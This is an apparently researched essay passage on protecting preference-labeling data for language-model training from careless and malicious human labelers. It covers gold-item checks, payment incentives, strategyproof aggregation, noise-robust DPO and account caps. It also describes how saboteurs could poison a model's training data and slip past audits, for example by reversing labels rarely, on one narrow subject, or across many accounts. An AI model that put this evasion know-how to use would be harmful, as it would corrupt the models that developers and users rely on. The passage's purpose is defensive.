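The last stage covers the items where a lie would do the most harm. The requester can rank the ordinary items with a reward model, as Shi and colleagues did, and have three experts relabel the top 1,600, or about 1%. This takes 4,800 expert labels. The experts' answers replace the original ones, so the defense works even if nobody identifies the liars.

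These items also test the labelers, each of whom will have seen about five. A labeler who saw five and reversed every answer would get at least four wrong 82% of the time, compared with 0.3% for an honest labeler.

| Stage | What the requester checks | Expert labels | Bad labelers it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | 20 gold items per labeler, from a pool of 100 | 500 | Anyone who takes care only during the test, or has seen the answers |
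| Hidden gold | 10 items per labeler, from a pool of 500 | 2,500 | Colluders who share the items, and saboteurs who rarely lie |
| Follow-up on suspects | 25–50 ordinary answers from each of about 100 people | 3,500 | Anyone the hidden gold didn't flag |
| Random audit | 2,000 ordinary items | 2,000 | Saboteurs who lie on one narrow subject |
| High-stakes safety items | 1,600 items, three experts each | 4,800 | Saboteurs with a target the requester didn't think of |
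| Total | | 13,300 | |

The total is 2.7% of the labels the requester bought. At five minutes per expert label, it comes to about 1,100 hours of work.

A saboteur who quietly favors one company's products could pass every stage. The reward model's accuracy isn't a reliable warning either. Reversing 10% of labels lowered it by 0.9 points, a loss Wu describes as "unlikely to trigger any quality audit".

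### Paying people to be careful

The requester can reduce the number of shirkers it has to catch by making shirking a bad deal. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that without monitoring, even people who mean no harm will drift into random answers that save effort. A labeler who cares only about money will read an item carefully if

q × penalty > value of the effort saved,

where q is the chance of a check.

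*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America survey of 160 US data workers, reports a median wage of $15 an hour. If careful reading takes two minutes, the effort is worth 50 cents at that wage. With ten hidden gold items in 500, q is 2%, so the penalty has to exceed $25 per checked item.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) derives the same rule for trusted reports that can be wrong. The penalty is then the difference between what a careful and a careless labeler can expect to earn on a checked item. A careful labeler is right 84% of the time and a guesser 50%, so a $25 difference requires a bonus of about $74 for each right answer. An honest labeler would earn around $620 in bonuses on top of $250 in wages.

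Threatening dismissal is much cheaper. In the staged plan, a guesser has about a 75% chance of losing the job. Guessing saves $250 of effort over 500 items, so it stops being worthwhile once future work is worth more than about $330 to the labeler, or 22 hours' work at $15 an hour.

Another idea is to pay labelers for agreeing with one another, a family of methods known as peer prediction. In the simplest version, a labeler gets a bonus for giving the same label as a randomly chosen colleague. Being careful is the best way to earn the bonus if everyone else is careful, but if everyone else picks the longer response, a labeler does best by picking it too.

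Researchers have designed more elaborate payment rules under which labelers as a group earn the most by making an honest effort. Gao and colleagues show that these rules depend on labelers having nothing else to coordinate on, but in practice anyone can see an answer's length or formatting without reading it. They proved that a payment rule based only on labelers' reports cannot guarantee that honesty pays best unless it uses advance knowledge of how those reports are distributed. Without that knowledge, when careful reading takes effort, there is always some situation in which all labelers would earn more by judging on a feature like length or formatting.

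They then compared two payment schemes that use trusted labels. Both reward agreement with the trusted label on checked items. On unchecked items, one pays for agreement with other labelers and the other pays a flat rate. For every existing agreement method that met their conditions, the flat-rate scheme needed no more checks than the agreement scheme to make honesty the best choice.

This is because labelers lose agreement pay when they disagree with a lazy crowd. Suppose each match on an unchecked item earns 20 cents, everyone else picks the longer response, and length has nothing to do with quality. A careful reader will match the crowd only half the time, losing an average of 10 cents per unchecked item on top of the 50 cents of effort. With the same $25 difference on checked items, the requester has to raise the checking rate from 2% to about 2.4%.

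*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that the proof's conclusion is unsurprising because it assumes that paying for agreement is equivalent to zero checks. But it accepts that the criticism of agreement pay may be very strong wherever labelers can use low-effort signals. Response length is one such signal in preference labeling, since labelers already tend to favor longer responses. A flat rate with hidden checks looks like the better choice.

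### Labelers who want to change the model

None of these payments deters a saboteur, who wants the labels to be wrong. Someone who reverses 2% of their answers will miss, on average, only about 0.14 more of the ten hidden items than an honest labeler. Even with the $74 bonus, that costs them about $10. A rival company or a government could easily cover the loss, and would open another account if the saboteur were dismissed.

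Some labelers may have milder motives, such as wanting the model to share their politics. According to *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, even one such labeler can make the result of one existing training method almost arbitrarily bad. In the proof, a labeler claims a very strong preference about a feature of the responses that nobody cares about. The honest labelers' feedback provides no evidence against that preference, so this labeler alone decides how the model treats the feature.

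The paper proves that with k labelers, any method that removes every incentive to lie can produce a model that serves them k times worse than the best one. The proof uses a classic result about elections. A voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either let one fixed voter decide or only ever choose between two fixed options, and both are bad ways to combine the views of 1,000 people.

The proposed compromise fits a separate reward model to each labeler and takes the median weight for each feature. If 999 people put almost no weight on a feature, the thousandth person's weight can be anything without moving the median much. Because each fitted weight is uncertain, the method chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic plausible estimate.

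Labelers still have a small incentive to lie, proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels per person, so quadrupling each person's labels halves that incentive. The guarantee applies to rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, and 500 labels are far too few to fit a separate neural network to each person.

### Limiting what one person can do

If each labeler provides 500 labels, one labeler supplies 0.1% of the data, a fifth of the share that damaged safety scores in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

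The cap works only if one person can't hold many accounts, and some of the spammers caught at Scale AI reportedly came back. A person's influence grows faster than their number of accounts, because two accounts can outvote an honest labeler. If the requester assigns items at random, a person with ten of the 1,000 accounts will control the majority on about 45 items. A person with 50 accounts will control it on about 1,160.

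The requester can check identity documents and look for accounts that share a device or a bank account. It should also count labelers who are likely to act together as a single labeler. For instance, it could allow each staffing agency or AI model only one of the three votes on an item.

Lowering the cap to 250 labels per person means the requester needs 2,000 people to do the same work. Testing each of them with ten hidden gold items doubles the number of expert labels needed for the gold pool, to 5,000, if each item still retires after 20 showings.

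Another precaution is to keep labels out of training until the labeler who made them has passed. In the staged plan, this means waiting until the labeler has answered all ten hidden items and the experts have finished any follow-up. The requester should also keep a permanent record of who made each label, so that it can remove a saboteur's work if evidence turns up months later.

Crowdsourcing platforms usually delete all of a dismissed worker's answers and have others redo them, according to Jin and colleagues. Dismissing the 37 guessers would delete about 18,000 labels, and replacing those would take 37 more people. Some of the early labels may have been good, but ten hidden items are too few to show when someone stopped trying. There is even less reason to keep a saboteur's other labels, since the saboteur may have answered honestly on most subjects to avoid detection. If a model has already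 been trained on the labels, deleting them won't change the model until the requester retrains it.

### Training that tolerates wrong labels

Some bad labels will remain, so the requester can also choose a training method that accounts for them. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) corrects for randomly reversed labels in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on labelers' choices without a separate reward model. The same correction also works for training reward models.

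Training normally minimizes a loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the recorded choice. Let L(recorded) be that loss, L(reversed) the loss if the labeler had chosen the other response, and ε the share of labels that are reversed. The corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) × L(recorded) − ε × L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why this works, suppose A is the true choice. With probability 1 − ε the record shows A, and the numerator is (1 − ε)L(A) − εL(B). With probability ε it shows B, and the numerator is (1 − ε)L(B) − εL(A). Weighted by these probabilities, the two average to (1 − 2ε)L(A), because the L(B) terms cancel. Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives L(A), the loss the requester would have had with correct labels.

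The correction is right on average, but it makes individual labels noisier, so training needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, where ε is the fraction of labels reversed. That is 1.6 times as much at 10%, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrected method on writing positive movie reviews, with 40% of the labels reversed. It scored 0.99 for positive sentiment, the same as training on clean labels, while ordinary DPO scored 0.88. The task was easy because they had kept only pairs with a clear winner.

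In a harder test, the correction recovered only part of the loss. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 comparisons, some of them randomly reversed. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred this model's responses to those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels, so 50% means the two models were equally good.

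| Training method | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues' correction, given the true rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO, another 2026 method | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Luo and colleagues give each label a weight. A weight of 1 uses the label as given, ½ ignores it and 0 reverses it. All weights start at 1, and training lowers a label's weight only if the model's prediction disagrees with the label strongly enough. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) similarly estimates a separate chance of reversal for each pair.

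Luo and colleagues' method lowered the weight of about 30% of the reversed labels and 11–13% of the correct ones. Depending on the test, 24–50% of the labels it flagged were reversed. That is too unreliable for deleting labels automatically, but an expert who checked flagged labels would find errors about twice as often as one who checked labels at random.

Any such method also has a minimum error rate. Suppose a label is as likely to be reversed as correct, and the true scores of the two responses differ by d. Luo and colleagues proved that even a detector that knows those scores will be wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^d). This is 5% if the scores differ by three points, but 27% if they differ by one. Lies about close pairs are therefore hard to detect in training, as they are with gold-standard items.

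All of this assumes random errors. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) instead assume that an attacker chooses which labels to reverse, up to a limit K that the requester knows. For a simplified kind of language model, they can calculate in advance how much reversing each label would affect training. This effect depends on how different the two responses are, not on which one the labeler chose, so an attacker who only reverses labels can't change how the pairs rank by effect. The method deletes the K pairs with the largest effect.

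They reversed 48,000 of 160,000 labels, or 30%, and measured the trained model's distance from one trained on clean labels. When the attacker picked the highest-impact pairs, deletion cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Against a subtler attack aimed at a particular behavior, they also added a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and deletion improved on the penalty alone by only 9%.

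Yang and colleagues call 30% corruption a severe stress test, and their method helped at 20–30%. At lower levels, throwing away good data could do more harm than the attack, so a requester worried about 0.5% corruption would do better to use the ranking to choose which items the experts relabel.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) studies a setting where several AI agents learn together and an attacker can change a share ε of the data in any way. If the data cover every situation well, the guaranteed upper bound on error grows roughly in proportion to ε. With patchier data, the best earlier bounds grow with √ε. At 0.5% corruption, √ε is 14 times as large as ε, so patchy coverage can make the guarantee much weaker.

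Hosseini and Abdolali's method, which can learn to reverse a labeler's answers, suits large crowds because it doesn't need two labelers to judge the same item. In simulations where most labelers were reliable, it correctly identified whom to trust about 99% of the time. But it gives each labeler a single trust value, so someone who lies about only one subject would keep a high value.

### What AI developers disclose

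AI developers have published little about how they check labelers. OpenAI's agreement cutoff for InstructGPT and Anthropic's decision not to filter on agreement both date from 2022. Outsiders can't tell how many gold-standard items either company uses today or how many labelers it dismisses, even with Cox's more recent reporting on OpenAI's contractors.

Liu and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, say that current practice relies on "an honor code or some cumbersome expert-based checking" and that the engineers who receive the labels usually treat them as correct.

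Developers have good reason to keep gold items and warning signs secret, but they could publish summary statistics without helping anyone cheat. These could include the share of labels that experts rechecked, how often the experts disagreed with the original labels, and how many labelers the company dismissed.

### The cost to honest labelers

Heavy policing can punish people for conditions their employer created. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those who worked to time estimates said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. The union campaigns for these workers, and its 160 respondents may not be typical, but both problems would cause honest people to fail gold items. If haste raised an honest labeler's error rate from 16% to 25%, their chance of becoming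 a suspect in the staged plan would rise from 6% to 22%.

Dismissal is also a severe penalty for people with little money. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and the report lists unclear evaluation standards and sudden loss of access to work among their problems. Dismissal is a cheap deterrent because it is so severe, which also means that a wrongful dismissal seriously harms the labeler.

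Several remedies cost the requester little. It can pay for the entry test and allow a second attempt with new items. The second attempt would cut wrongful rejections from about 30 in 1,000 honest labelers to one. It would also let in 11% of guessers instead of 6%, but the hidden gold would catch most of those later. Suspects can keep working for full pay during the follow-up, since their labels stay out of training anyway. If many people fail the same items, the requester should check the instructions and the time limit before blaming the labelers.

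Dismissed labelers should also be able to appeal. In the staged plan, dismissals are based on relabeled ordinary items, so the requester can show them the evidence without revealing hidden gold items. If all 37 dismissed labelers appealed and two new experts each judged ten disputed answers per labeler, the appeals would take 740 expert labels.

Appeals would help the requester too. Suspects could also challenge the hidden items they missed, once those items were no longer in use. If the answer key is wrong for one of those items, about 17 of the 20 people who see it will get an undeserved miss, and a complaint may be the quickest way to find the mistake. Other complaints may show that the labeler and the expert have different tastes, in which case the requester should stop using the item as a test.
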